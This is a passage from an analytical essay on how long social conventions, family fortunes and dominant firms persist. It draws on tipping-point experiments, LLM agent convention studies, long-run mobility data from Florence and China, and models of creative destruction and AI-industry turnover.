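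The theorem also assumes that people deviate independently. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance of a crisis in which every trader is as likely to switch units as not. In a town of 100, such a crisis has a 98% chance of tipping the town from pounds to kilos, and in a town of a million it is practically certain to do so. The half-life of pounds is then about 70 years, however large the town. A government can deliberately cause the same kind of switch by announcing a date for everyone to change over. Sandholm and Pauzner limit their conclusion to cases without a "centralized effort to switch". Over thousands of years, the frequency of events that make many people reconsider at once probably matters more than the rate of individual deviation.

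### Deliberate deviation

People often break conventions because they want to change them. *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2017) cites a laboratory experiment by Lim and Neary in which subjects deviated from their best response 2.25% of the time when it was also the option they preferred, and 20.85% of the time when it wasn't.

Hwang and colleagues show that when people sometimes break conventions, this can help preserve the ones that harm most people. In their model, a rich group and a poor group must agree on how to divide what they produce. Suppose there are 10 landlords and 100 tenants. An equal contract gives the landlord and the tenant 3 points each, an unequal one gives the landlord 4 and the tenant 1, and disagreement gives both nothing. Landlords will accept the equal contract if at least 58 of the 100 tenants insist on it, and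 tenants will accept the unequal one if at least 8 of the 10 landlords do.

If each side deviates only in its own favour, and does so 10% of the time, tenants have about a 4 in 10^32 chance per period of overturning the unequal contract, while landlords have about a 4 in 10 million chance of overturning the equal one. The unequal contract lasts far longer, even though it produces less in total and nobody enforces it, because tenants are the larger group, and a larger group is much less likely to have a given share of its members deviate at once by chance. The same can happen if the poor mostly deal with people nearby while the rich have wider connections.

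This disadvantage depends on tenants acting independently. A union that organised 58 of them could end the unequal contract immediately.

### Experiments on committed minorities

A committed minority is a group whose members always break a convention, whatever others do. Because they all deviate in every period, their deviations don't have to coincide by chance.

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own partner's choices. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name.

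In five of the groups, less than 25% of the members were confederates, and they failed every time. By the end, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name. In the other five groups, between 25% and 31% were confederates, and a majority adopted the new name every time. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues don't regard 25% as a universal threshold. In their model, the threshold is 25% when people base their choices on about the last 12 interactions, and it rises with longer memories but stays well below 50%. Their participants also had no emotional attachment to the names. Adding a bias towards the established convention to the model raised the threshold only slightly, but the researchers didn't test this on people.

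A large enough committed minority can overturn a convention quickly, even in a huge population. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim (2014), in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game*, found that above the threshold, the time to reach consensus grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. A convention's lifespan then depends mainly on how often such minorities form. If one forms every thousand years on average, the convention has a half-life of about 700 years. But a quarter of the population is a lot of people, and the experimenters supplied the minority instead of waiting for one to form.

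In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar experiment with AI language models from 2023 and 2024. Pairs of agents chose between the letters Q and M, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last few interactions. Groups that started without a convention usually settled on M. The researchers then started groups with a consensus on one letter and added agents that always chose the other.

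| Model | Agents | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any outside pressure, while it took two thirds of the group to overturn M among Llama 2 agents. Individual agents showed no significant preference between the letters on their first move. The bias towards M appeared only after they interacted, so testing a single agent would not have revealed which convention would be hard to change.

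These thresholds may not carry over to people. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls simulations with language models "still unreliable" because the agents behave inconsistently and have their own biases. But agents increasingly deal with one another, so their conventions matter in their own right. *Indirect tipping* (2026) treats committed agents as attackers and finds that indirect transitions are possible in some sets of conventions, because some changes are much easier than others. An attacker too weak to overturn a convention directly might then overturn it in stages, as in Ellison's model of small steps.

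## Do advantages in wealth and influence compound or fade?

Unlike a convention, a fortune or a following belongs to particular people, who can lose it while society stays the same. For example, a small group might always hold most of a society's wealth while the families in that group change.

### Random growth

Luck alone can produce extreme inequality. The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that firms grow by random percentages that don't depend on their size, and economists have applied the same rule to wealth. Suppose all families start equally rich, and each year a family's wealth rises by 22% or falls by 18%, with equal probability. Wealth after t years is the starting amount multiplied by t random factors, so its logarithm is a random walk whose spread grows with the square root of t. After 100 years, a family one standard deviation above the median is about 7 times as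 rich as the median family. After 400 years, it is about 55 times as rich.

Inequality grows forever in this model, but a head start matters less and less. If one family starts ten times richer than another, the expected gap between the logarithms of their wealth stays the same, while the effects of luck keep growing. If one family's wealth has a permanently higher growth rate, however, the expected gap grows in proportion to time and eventually outweighs the effects of luck.

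| Years | Chance of being ahead after starting ten times richer | Chance of being ahead after starting equal but growing 1% a year faster |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 87% |
| 10,000 | 53% | 99.98% |

So whether an advantage lasts for thousands of years depends less on its size than on whether it makes further growth faster.

### Stable inequality with changing members

Real fortunes also end. Suppose each fortune starts at the same size and grows 2% a year faster than the economy, but has a 3% chance each year of ending through a bad investment, a war or a spendthrift heir. When one ends, a new fortune of the starting size replaces it.

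If g is the growth rate, a fortune takes ln(w)/g years to reach w times its starting size. If d is the hazard rate, its chance of surviving that long is e^(−d × ln(w)/g), or w^(−d/g). This gives a Pareto distribution, the pattern economists usually find among the very rich. The distribution stays the same from year to year even though every fortune in it eventually ends.

| Chance of ending each year | Half-life of a fortune | Chance of lasting another century | Share of wealth owned by the richest 1% |
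|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 5% | 22% |
| 2.5% | 28 years | 8% | 40% |
| 2.2% | 32 years | 11% | 66% |
| 2% or less | 35 years or more | 14% or more | rises towards 100% |

In the first row, the richest 1% always own 22% of the wealth, but 95% of the fortunes they hold today will be gone within a century. Lowering the hazard to 2.2% triples their share, but a typical fortune lasts only nine years longer. The level of inequality is therefore a poor predictor of how long anyone stays among the richest.

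### Preferential attachment

Influence often grows because newcomers connect to whoever is already well connected. The physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert modelled this process, which they called preferential attachment. In their model, members join a network one at a time, and each links to an existing member with a probability proportional to that member's number of connections. The model works like a Pólya urn to which new colours keep being added.

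In a network of t members, the i-th to join has about √(t/i) connections on average. In a network of 100,000, the 10th member has about 100 connections and the 1,000th has about 10. When the network reaches 10 million members, they have about 1,000 and 100. The 10th member always has about ten times as many connections as the 1,000th, but its share of all connections falls from 0.05% to 0.005% because newcomers add connections of their own.

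Ginestra Bianconi and Barabási added differences in quality. A member's chance of attracting a link is then proportional to its quality multiplied by its existing connections. Its connections grow as (t/i)^b, where t is the number of members in the network, i is the member's place in the order of joining, and b is higher for better members. Suppose b is 0.4 for the 10th member and 0.6 for the 1,000th. When the network has a million members, the older member still leads by about 100 connections to 63. The better member catches up when the network reaches 10 million, 10,000 times its size when that member joined.

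If the network stops growing before then, the older member keeps its lead. Growth had the opposite effect in Sandholm and Pauzner's model, where it protected the first convention. Newcomers in that model needed to match what everyone else was doing, while newcomers to this network only need to choose whom to follow.

### Experiments on early success

It is hard to tell from a single history whether a hit song succeeded because it was good or because it got ahead early. To get around this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran several histories at once in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

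One group saw only the names of the songs and bands, so its downloads measured each song's appeal. The researchers divided the other participants among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where people could also see how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and the most downloaded songs differed between worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

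Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could become real. In an experiment with 12,207 participants, reported in *Leading the Herd Astray*, they inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least downloaded song appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover and take the lead even if many people simply choose the most popular one. A substantial minority resists and chooses what is best, which gives others a reason to do the same. This requires people to be able to recognise quality for themselves, which they can do with a song in three minutes but can't do as readily with a constitution.

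Van de Rijt and colleagues tested cumulative advantage outside the laboratory in *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics* (2014). They gave randomly chosen recipients an early success, such as donations to a fundraising project, an award to a Wikipedia editor or signatures on a petition. The recipients later did better than a control group, but a larger early success added little further benefit.

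In the urn models, an early lead is permanent only if attractiveness rises at least in proportion to past success. The diminishing returns in these experiments suggest that the feedback is weaker than that, at least over the weeks or months they covered. If so, an arbitrary early success would help people without deciding their final position.

### Six centuries in Florence

Family advantages usually shrink from one generation to the next. Economists measure this with the intergenerational elasticity, the percentage by which children's earnings rise when their parents' earnings are 1% higher. If it is 0.5, people whose parents earned 10% more than average will earn about 5% more than average. If each generation's earnings depend only on those of the generation before, an elasticity of b leaves a fraction b^n of the original advantage after n generations.

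| Elasticity per generation | Time for an advantage to halve | Left after 20 generations | Left after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 generation | 1 in a million | 1 in 10^30 |
| 0.85 | 4 generations | 4% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 0.9 | 7 generations | 12% | 1 in 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 69 generations | 82% | 37% |

Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, measured how much of families' economic advantage remained after about 20 generations. In 1427, Florence surveyed the wealth and occupations of about 10,000 families for a new tax. They matched the surnames in that survey to the city's 2011 tax records and found about 800 surnames in both, shared by 52,000 living taxpayers.

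"Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run: Florence 1427–2011" compares Florentine taxpayers in 1427 with taxpayers who had the same surnames in 2011, and finds an elasticity of about 0.04 between the earnings of the two groups. People whose surname was at the 90th percentile of earnings in 1427 earned about 5% more in 2011 than people whose surname was at the 10th. The corresponding difference in property wealth was about 12%. Surnames common among lawyers, bankers and goldsmiths in 1427 are also slightly more common in those occupations today.

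An elasticity of 0.04 is surprisingly high after six centuries. The parent–child elasticity in Italy today is around 0.5, and at that rate only a millionth of the original advantage would have remained. A constant elasticity of 0.85 would produce the observed figure, but Barone and Mocetti think that mobility was much lower before industrialisation. They calculate that if the elasticity fell to 0.5 during the twentieth century, it must have been slightly above 0.9 before then. If grandparents also have a direct influence, a parent–child elasticity slightly above 0.6 would have been enough.

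The advantage fades on all of these estimates. With an elasticity of 0.85, about one ten-millionth of it would be left after 100 generations, or roughly 3,000 years. To keep a third of its advantage for that long, a family would need an elasticity of about 0.99 throughout.

### The dispute over surnames

Some of today's taxpayers may share a surname with someone who lived in Florence in 1427 without being descended from them, because their families moved to the city later. Such false matches should make persistence look weaker than it was, and the estimates rose slightly when Barone and Mocetti gave more weight to rare or typically Florentine names. When they reassigned the modern surnames at random a million times, fewer than 1% of the trials produced an elasticity as high as the real one.

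A second problem is that more than half of the surnames from 1427 had no match in 2011. If the missing families lost their advantages more quickly, the surviving families overstate how long advantages last. As an extreme test, Barone and Mocetti assumed that the missing families' advantages had vanished, which lowered the earnings elasticity to 0.016.

Using surnames, the economic historian Gregory Clark made the much bolder argument in *The Son Also Rises* (2014) that status persists at a high and fairly constant rate across countries and centuries. In his theory, families pass about 80% of an underlying endowment to the next generation, and income is only a noisy sign of that endowment. Because luck strongly affects income, the incomes of parents and children may correlate weakly even though the endowment fades slowly.

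Barone and Mocetti show that their results fit this theory too. If the elasticity is b₁ over one generation and b_m over m generations, the endowment's persistence is (b_m/b₁)^(1/(m − 1)). With elasticities of 0.5 over one generation and 0.04 over 20, persistence is about 0.88 per generation. Even at that rate, only about a millionth of an income advantage would be left after 100 generations.

Critics object that averaging by surname hides the rises and falls of individual families. Chetty and colleagues argued in 2014 that by focusing on distinctive surnames, Clark measures how quickly ethnic groups converge rather than how quickly families do. Suppose two groups never mix and keep a 20% gap in average income, while advantages within each group halve every generation. After ten generations, a family's original position within its group makes almost no difference, but someone comparing surnames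 that identify the groups would conclude that status hardly fades.

This objection has less force for Florence, where Barone and Mocetti used ordinary surnames from a single city without explicit racial divisions. The objection also suggests that a group's advantage could last much longer than a family's. If people inherit membership of a group, and the groups stay unequal, families in different groups don't regress to a common average.

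### China after two revolutions

The Chinese revolutions took away most of what rich families could leave to their children. Alesina, Seror and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, followed three generations of rural families through them. Before the Communist Revolution, landlords and rich peasants owned six times as much land per household as everyone else. Afterwards they owned no more than poor peasants. The average county's Gini coefficient for land, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, fell from 0.5 to under 0.1. During the Cultural Revolution, the government closed schools and universities for long periods and, when they reopened, excluded the children of the old elite.

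By 2010, the grandchildren of that elite were earning 16% more than other people and had over 11% more years of schooling. They had a 14.5% chance of being in the top tenth of earners, compared with 10% if family background made no difference. The corresponding figure is 14.1% for the United States and 10.1% for Taiwan.

Alesina and colleagues attribute part of the recovery to skills, values and family connections. The grandchildren did better on reading tests than others with the same schooling and worked longer hours. These patterns were much stronger among those who lived with their parents and absent among those whose parents had died early. The recovery was also greater in counties with strong kinship clans.

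The study shows that expropriation doesn't erase a family's advantages within two generations. But a 14.5% chance of reaching the top tenth is far from a permanent upper class, and three generations are too few to tell whether the remaining advantage is still fading. The advantage also didn't survive by compounding, since the families had lost their land and passed on mostly knowledge and habits, which each generation had to learn again.

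### If capital can replace labour

AI could change this by making inherited wealth much more important than inherited skill. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to keep concentrating until a war or some other shock interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past, but that his account will probably hold once the economy is fully automated.

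In the past, labour limited how much capital was worth. A third hammer isn't much use to someone with two hands, so as capital accumulates, its returns fall and wages rise. If doubling capital more than halves the return on each unit, capital owners as a group earn less in total. Economists have also questioned Piketty's assumptions about saving. According to *Is Piketty's Second Law of Capitalism Fundamental?*, Piketty assumes that people keep saving the same net share of income even as growth falls to zero, whereas in standard theories, which fit US data better, net saving also falls to zero.

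But if robots can do all the work, including building more robots, extra capital stays useful without extra workers. Capital owners' share of income, historically between 20% and 40%, then approaches 100%. Trammell and Patel expect income inequality to settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95 if everyone faces the same tax rate, saves the same share of their income, earns the same return and experiences no shocks to their wealth. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

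That stable case would also keep everyone's relative position the same, without anyone having to stop others from catching up. If all fortunes grow at the same rate, with no luck involved, a family that starts with a thousandth of the world's wealth keeps a thousandth forever, unless heirs divide it.

Wealth gaps grow if saving rates or returns differ. If two fortunes start equal and one grows 1% a year faster, it will be about 22,000 times larger after a thousand years. Trammell and Patel expect the richest investors to keep earning higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

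Trammell and Patel also expect one of today's main sources of new fortunes to disappear. Founders can now become richer than heirs, but once AI systems can do founders' work, the gains will go to the systems' owners. Even if new firms keep replacing old ones, the same investors could own both. Influence might become entrenched for similar reasons. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that labour-replacing AI would reduce society's incentives to care about people while making existing powers more effective.

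### Replies from economists

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. He points out that capital can grow without limit only if its return stays above depreciation plus the return savers require, however much capital already exists. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware keeps replacing it. If it depreciates by 30% a year and savers want another 3%, new machines must always produce at least 33% of their cost a year. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that level, and capital's share might then stop rising at 70% or 80%.

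This would leave people with some wages, but ownership could still concentrate. Albrecht's model assumes that all households are equally patient. If some are more patient, they will keep saving after the return has fallen too low for everyone else. In the standard model they eventually own all the capital, as the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928.

People might also want some services only from other people. In a 2026 discussion with Patel, the economist Alex Imas described an experiment in which buyers would pay much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by an AI. If people get enough of everything machines can make, they may spend most of their money on human doctors, tutors and artists, and labour's share of income could stay high. Trammell replied that some people never get enough of what capital can buy, such as the means to explore the universe. He argued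 that they will save more than others, so in the long run they will own most of the wealth and decide what the economy produces.

Each side has a consistent model, but nobody has data from a fully automated economy. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that most existing estimates show capital to be a poor substitute for labour, and their prediction depends on AI changing that.

### What would still break up fortunes?

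Even in a fully automated economy, fortunes could shrink when owners divide them among heirs, spend them, pay taxes or have bad luck.

**Division among heirs.** If two heirs split a fortune every 30 years, it must grow about 2.3% a year faster than the world's total wealth for each heir to hold as large a share of that wealth as the parents did. With more heirs, it must grow faster still. But division has no effect if the heirs marry equally rich people, and the old Chinese elite did tend to marry one another. Owners can also put a fortune in a trust that never divides it, and if people stopped dying, there would be no inheritances to divide.

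**Spending.** Trammell and Patel think that spending sprees would become the main limit on family fortunes, and that a family that spent its capital could almost never earn it back. Owners might therefore try harder to restrict what their heirs can spend. Family trusts can already do this, and AI trustees might follow the owners' instructions more reliably than human trustees. Landowners could once entail an estate so that no heir could sell it, but most Western countries abolished entails one to two centuries ago.

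Spending sprees also make spendthrift families lose their fortunes, so the fortunes that survive belong increasingly to owners who rarely spend. This is the same selection effect described earlier for fragile and sturdy institutions. The lost money may end up with other rich savers, so wealth doesn't necessarily become more evenly spread.

**Bad luck.** An investor who takes too much risk eventually goes bust, while one who takes too little falls behind. The Kelly rule, a formula for choosing how much to risk, maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Under simplified conditions, if everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth. Luck can still change how these investors rank in wealth, unless they all hold the same investments in the same proportions.

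**Taxation.** A progressive tax could directly limit the concentration of wealth, and Trammell and Patel favour a global one on capital. They note that owners could move their wealth to low-tax countries more easily than today, because robot factories don't need a local workforce. Higher returns would also make moving wealth faster. An investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment into one would have twice as much there as in the other after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and within a year if it earns 100%.

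Albrecht objects that even a global tax would discourage saving. While people still work for a living, less capital would mean lower wages, so workers would bear much of the cost. Other economists would rather tax consumption or land. But Trammell and Patel calculate that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would still let ownership of capital become completely concentrated if larger fortunes earn higher returns. At present, taxes on natural resources couldn't raise much more than 5% of total income.

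Whether these taxes and property rights last depends on who controls the government. In *Dos Capital*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it unwise to expect today's property rights to survive the arrival of superintelligent AI, and adds that AIs allowed to own property could end up with all the capital. A fortune can compound for a thousand years only if courts keep recognising its owner throughout. If a legal order has a half-life of 200 years, and its fall wipes out the fortunes that depend on it, even a perfectly managed trust has only about a 3% chance of lasting a thousand years.

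## Do dominant firms still get replaced, and does AI speed it up?

Many large fortunes consist of shares in firms, and a firm can lose its customers to a rival with a better product. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this creative destruction. It is the main reason to expect market dominance won't last, however large the incumbent's advantages.

### A model of creative destruction

In 1992 the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt turned Schumpeter's idea into a mathematical model. They received half of the 2025 economics prize for this theory of "sustained growth through creative destruction" (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

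In the model in *The Schumpeterian Growth Paradigm* (Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, 2015), one firm makes the best version of a product and everybody buys from it. People can either work for that firm or do research. Each researcher makes λ discoveries a year on average, and each discovery improves the product by a fixed percentage. Whoever makes a discovery takes over the whole market until the next discovery. If z people do research, the leader's hazard rate, meaning the rate at which it gets replaced, is λz per year.

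This hazard, λz, affects how much research people do. If the leader's yearly profit is π and the interest rate is r, a permanent monopoly would be worth π/r, but one that lasts only until the next discovery is worth π/(r + λz). More research shortens each leader's monopoly, which makes it worth less and weakens the incentive to do research. The economy settles where the yearly profit from a discovery, divided by the wages paid to make it, equals r + λz.

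Suppose the interest rate is 5%, each discovery makes the product 20% better, the leader's profit is 25% of its wage bill, and if everybody did research, they would make an average of 0.5 discoveries a year. The hazard h then satisfies h + 0.05 = 0.25 × 1.2 × (0.5 − h), which gives a hazard of 7.7% a year and a half-life of nine years. If AI made every researcher twice as productive, 0.5 would become 1, the hazard would rise to 19% a year, and the half-life would fall below four years. The economy's growth rate would rise in the same proportion as the hazard, from 1.4% to 3.5% a year.

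In this model, faster innovation always means faster turnover. But that is partly because the model assumes that outsiders make all the discoveries.

### Why incumbents shelve inventions, and when they don't

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason for that assumption in 1962. A monopolist gains less from a new product than an outsider would, because the product mostly replaces the monopolist's existing sales. But Richard Gilbert and David Newbery pointed out in 1982 that a monopolist also has more to lose if someone else sells the product, so it may pay more than anyone else to own the invention.

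Together, these two effects can lead a firm to buy an invention to keep it off the market. Suppose a company will earn $100 million from its drug, and a start-up needs to spend $30 million to finish developing a substitute. With both drugs, the company would earn $120 million, so it would not spend $30 million on the substitute to gain $20 million. But if the start-up finishes the drug, it will earn $50 million, or $20 million after development costs, and the company's earnings will fall to $40 million. Both firms therefore gain if the company buys the project for between $20 million and $60 million and leaves the drug unfinished.

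*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) looked for such cases in data on more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies. It compared acquired projects that shared a therapeutic class and mechanism with one of the buyer's own drugs or projects to acquired projects that did not. The overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development. The difference was concentrated among buyers that faced little competition and among those with a long time left on their own patents.

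Only 22% of the start-ups' inventors ended up working for the buyers, so gaining staff doesn't seem to have been the reason for the purchases. Purchases of overlapping projects also cluster just below the size at which companies must report a deal to US antitrust authorities. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their data were killer acquisitions.

A firm that buys a rival to shut it down is blocking an alternative, which is hard lock-in on a small scale. But the firm has to do this again with every new rival, and the prospect of a buyout may encourage more people to start rival firms.

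Incumbents innovate when a rival is close behind. In later versions of Aghion and Howitt's model, a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can take the lead. Two firms that are level have a strong reason to innovate, because the winner escapes competition, while a firm that is far behind may give up. Aghion and colleagues cite data on 17 British industries from 1973 to 1994, in which innovation rose with competition up to a point, then fell as competition increased further. In a separate sample of over 5,000 lines of business, the arrival of advanced foreign firms raised productivity growth among firms near the technological frontier and lowered it among those far behind. So competition can entrench a leader if it pushes the leader to innovate and discourages the others.

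### How long firms stay at the top

Most listed companies don't last long. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 North American companies between 1950 and 2009, counting each as born when it first reported sales in a stock-market database and as dead when it stopped. A company's chance of dying in a given year hardly changed with its age, and the half-life was about ten years, or 7 to 12 depending on the method.

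Daepp and colleagues calculate that at a constant hazard of 10% a year, about 4,500 out of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100 and none would reach 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. The Japanese firm Kongo Gumi was founded in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. So either a few firms have much lower hazards than the rest, like the sturdy institutions in the earlier example, or the hazard falls at ages too old to observe in 60 years of data.

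Only 8% of the deaths were bankruptcies or liquidations, while 45% were mergers and acquisitions, after which the business often continued inside another firm. A company can also survive for decades after losing its market. A better measure of dominance is how long firms stay among the leaders of their industry.

*Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measured the chance that one of an industry's four largest firms by sales would drop out of the top four within four years. An earlier version, *Declining Industrial Dynamism* (2020), reported that this chance rose for several decades after 1970 and has fallen sharply since 2000. In an essay for MIT Technology Review, *How technology is slowing innovation* (2022), Bessen writes that it fell from over 20% to around 10%. The table converts such figures into half-lives, assuming that a firm's chance of dropping out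 stays constant over time.

| Chance of leaving the top four within four years | Half-life at the top | Chance of staying there for 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 years | 1 in 10^24 |
| 10% | 26 years | 1 in 275 billion |
| 1% | 276 years | 8% |
| 0.28% | 1,000 years | 50% |

Halving the rate of displacement is a big change for an economy, but it only lengthens a leader's half-life from 12 years to 26. For a leader to have even odds of lasting a thousand years, the rate would have to fall by another factor of 36. The rate rose before 2000, which suggests it can move in either direction, but not every measure shows that rise. Bennett, a strategy researcher, found that a firm's chance of staying in the top ranks from one year to the next has climbed steadily since the 1970s.

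Bessen and colleagues attribute most of the recent fall to software that leading firms build for their own use. *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen 2023) gives the example of Walmart, whose systems manage more than 100,000 items per store and adjust stock quickly as demand changes. These systems helped Walmart displace Sears and Kmart in the 1990s, and a start-up with one good idea can't easily copy them.

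Acquisitions don't seem to explain the fall. Michel notes in a summary of the research that purchases by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and have since stayed at around 0.6 per firm per year. Killer acquisitions may therefore matter a great deal in pharmaceuticals without being the reason leaders in most industries last longer.

The economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates offer a broader explanation, that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. They calibrated a model to the US economy of 1980, tried four possible causes of change, and compared the results with ten trends, including rising concentration and fewer new firms. Slower diffusion could account for most of the trends, according to EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), a think-tank report that builds on their work. As the gap between leading firms and the rest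 widens, the firms behind have less reason to try to catch up. ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024), from another think tank, disputes both this chain of causes and the modelling.

AI could weaken the advantage Bessen describes. If anyone can have complex software written cheaply, Walmart's systems will be easier to copy. But Walmart would still have its data, its warehouses and its experience of running them together, and Bessen thinks such systems are hard to imitate because of the combination.

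### Turnover in the AI industry

The lead in AI models has often passed from one company to another. OpenAI's GPT-4 led most rankings for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each led at least one prominent ranking, sometimes for only a few weeks. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, according to its *Our latest work*.

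Customers have switched more slowly than the rankings have changed. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was still the most widely used chatbot at the end of 2025. But Anthropic, a newer company, has also grown very large. It spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI found that its computing spending was growing faster than OpenAI's. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue exceeded $65 billion by August 2026.

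Rivals also copy new capabilities quickly. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, so customers don't depend on the developer to keep supplying it. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best models overall. Since January 2026, their average lag behind the best closed models has been four months. The lag is longer for some skills, and in cyber capabilities it was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI institute had estimated four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

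A leader that stopped improving its models would therefore lose its technical advantage within months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* draws a similar conclusion from models small enough to run on a home computer, which are at most about a year behind. But if the lag stays steady, the followers don't overtake anyone, and the same few companies could stay four months ahead indefinitely as long as they keep improving their models.

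Falling prices make it even harder to keep profiting from an old model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year because of competition, better hardware and better algorithms. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a factor of about 13. At a factor of ten, work that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. But running the newest models through the same tests costs at least as much as it used to, so a company at the frontier can still charge high prices for work that only its models can do.

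Cheap AI may hurt challengers to dominant firms most. In *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, Roytburg (2026) presents falling prices as a threat to the investment boom. If AI labs couldn't earn back their spending, the companies most likely to survive would be those with large profits from other businesses, such as Google and Microsoft.

The suppliers of chips and cloud computing have changed much less than the leading models. Nvidia was already the main supplier of AI chips when ChatGPT came out, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google were already the largest Western cloud companies. Entering these markets is expensive. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

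Nvidia faces growing competition from Google's own chip, the TPU. Shipments by Google's partner Broadcom reached roughly 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, and their total computing power had doubled in three months. Google already owns a large cloud business and one of the leading AI labs. If it overtook Nvidia, the chip market would have a new leader, but the AI industry as a whole would be no less concentrated.

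It is too early to conclude that these suppliers are unusually entrenched, because four years without a change would be likely even in a normal industry. If each of the three big cloud companies had the ordinary 10% chance of losing its position within four years, and these chances were independent, there would be a 73% chance that all three kept their positions.

Existing products give large companies another advantage. Google can put its models into its search engine and phones, and Microsoft can put AI into Word and Excel, so both can reach people who never chose an AI provider. A start-up with a slightly better model has to persuade those people to switch. These companies might also shut rivals out deliberately, but they benefit from their users' habits even if they don't.

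### When faster innovation doesn't bring faster turnover

Innovation displaces a leader only if somebody else does the innovating. Suppose an industry has one major innovation every ten years on average, and outsiders make half of them. The leader's risk of being displaced is then about 5% a year, which gives it a half-life of 14 years. If AI speeds up innovation tenfold but outsiders make only 5% of the innovations, the risk is still about 5% a year. If they make only 1%, the risk falls to about 1% a year and the half-life rises to 69 years.

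Large firms in the United States already seem to be making a larger share of unusual discoveries. In *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that the very largest firms' share of patents combining technologies in new ways declined until around 2000 and has since rebounded sharply. Other firms may still benefit, because knowledge from the largest firms' novel patents has also spread more since 2001, relative to knowledge from everyone else's.

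AI could raise the leader's share further by replacing human researchers, because fewer people could then leave to start competitors. People who leave a company take their knowledge with them, and Bessen lists such departures among the main ways that new technologies used to spread. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example.

But outsiders can use AI for research too, and the best model they can download is only a few months behind the leading ones. Faster progress helps an incumbent only if copying doesn't speed up as much as inventing. If AI research became ten times faster and the lag stayed at four months, followers would be as far behind as if they were 40 months behind today. They would be as close as they are now if the lag also shrank tenfold, to 12 days.

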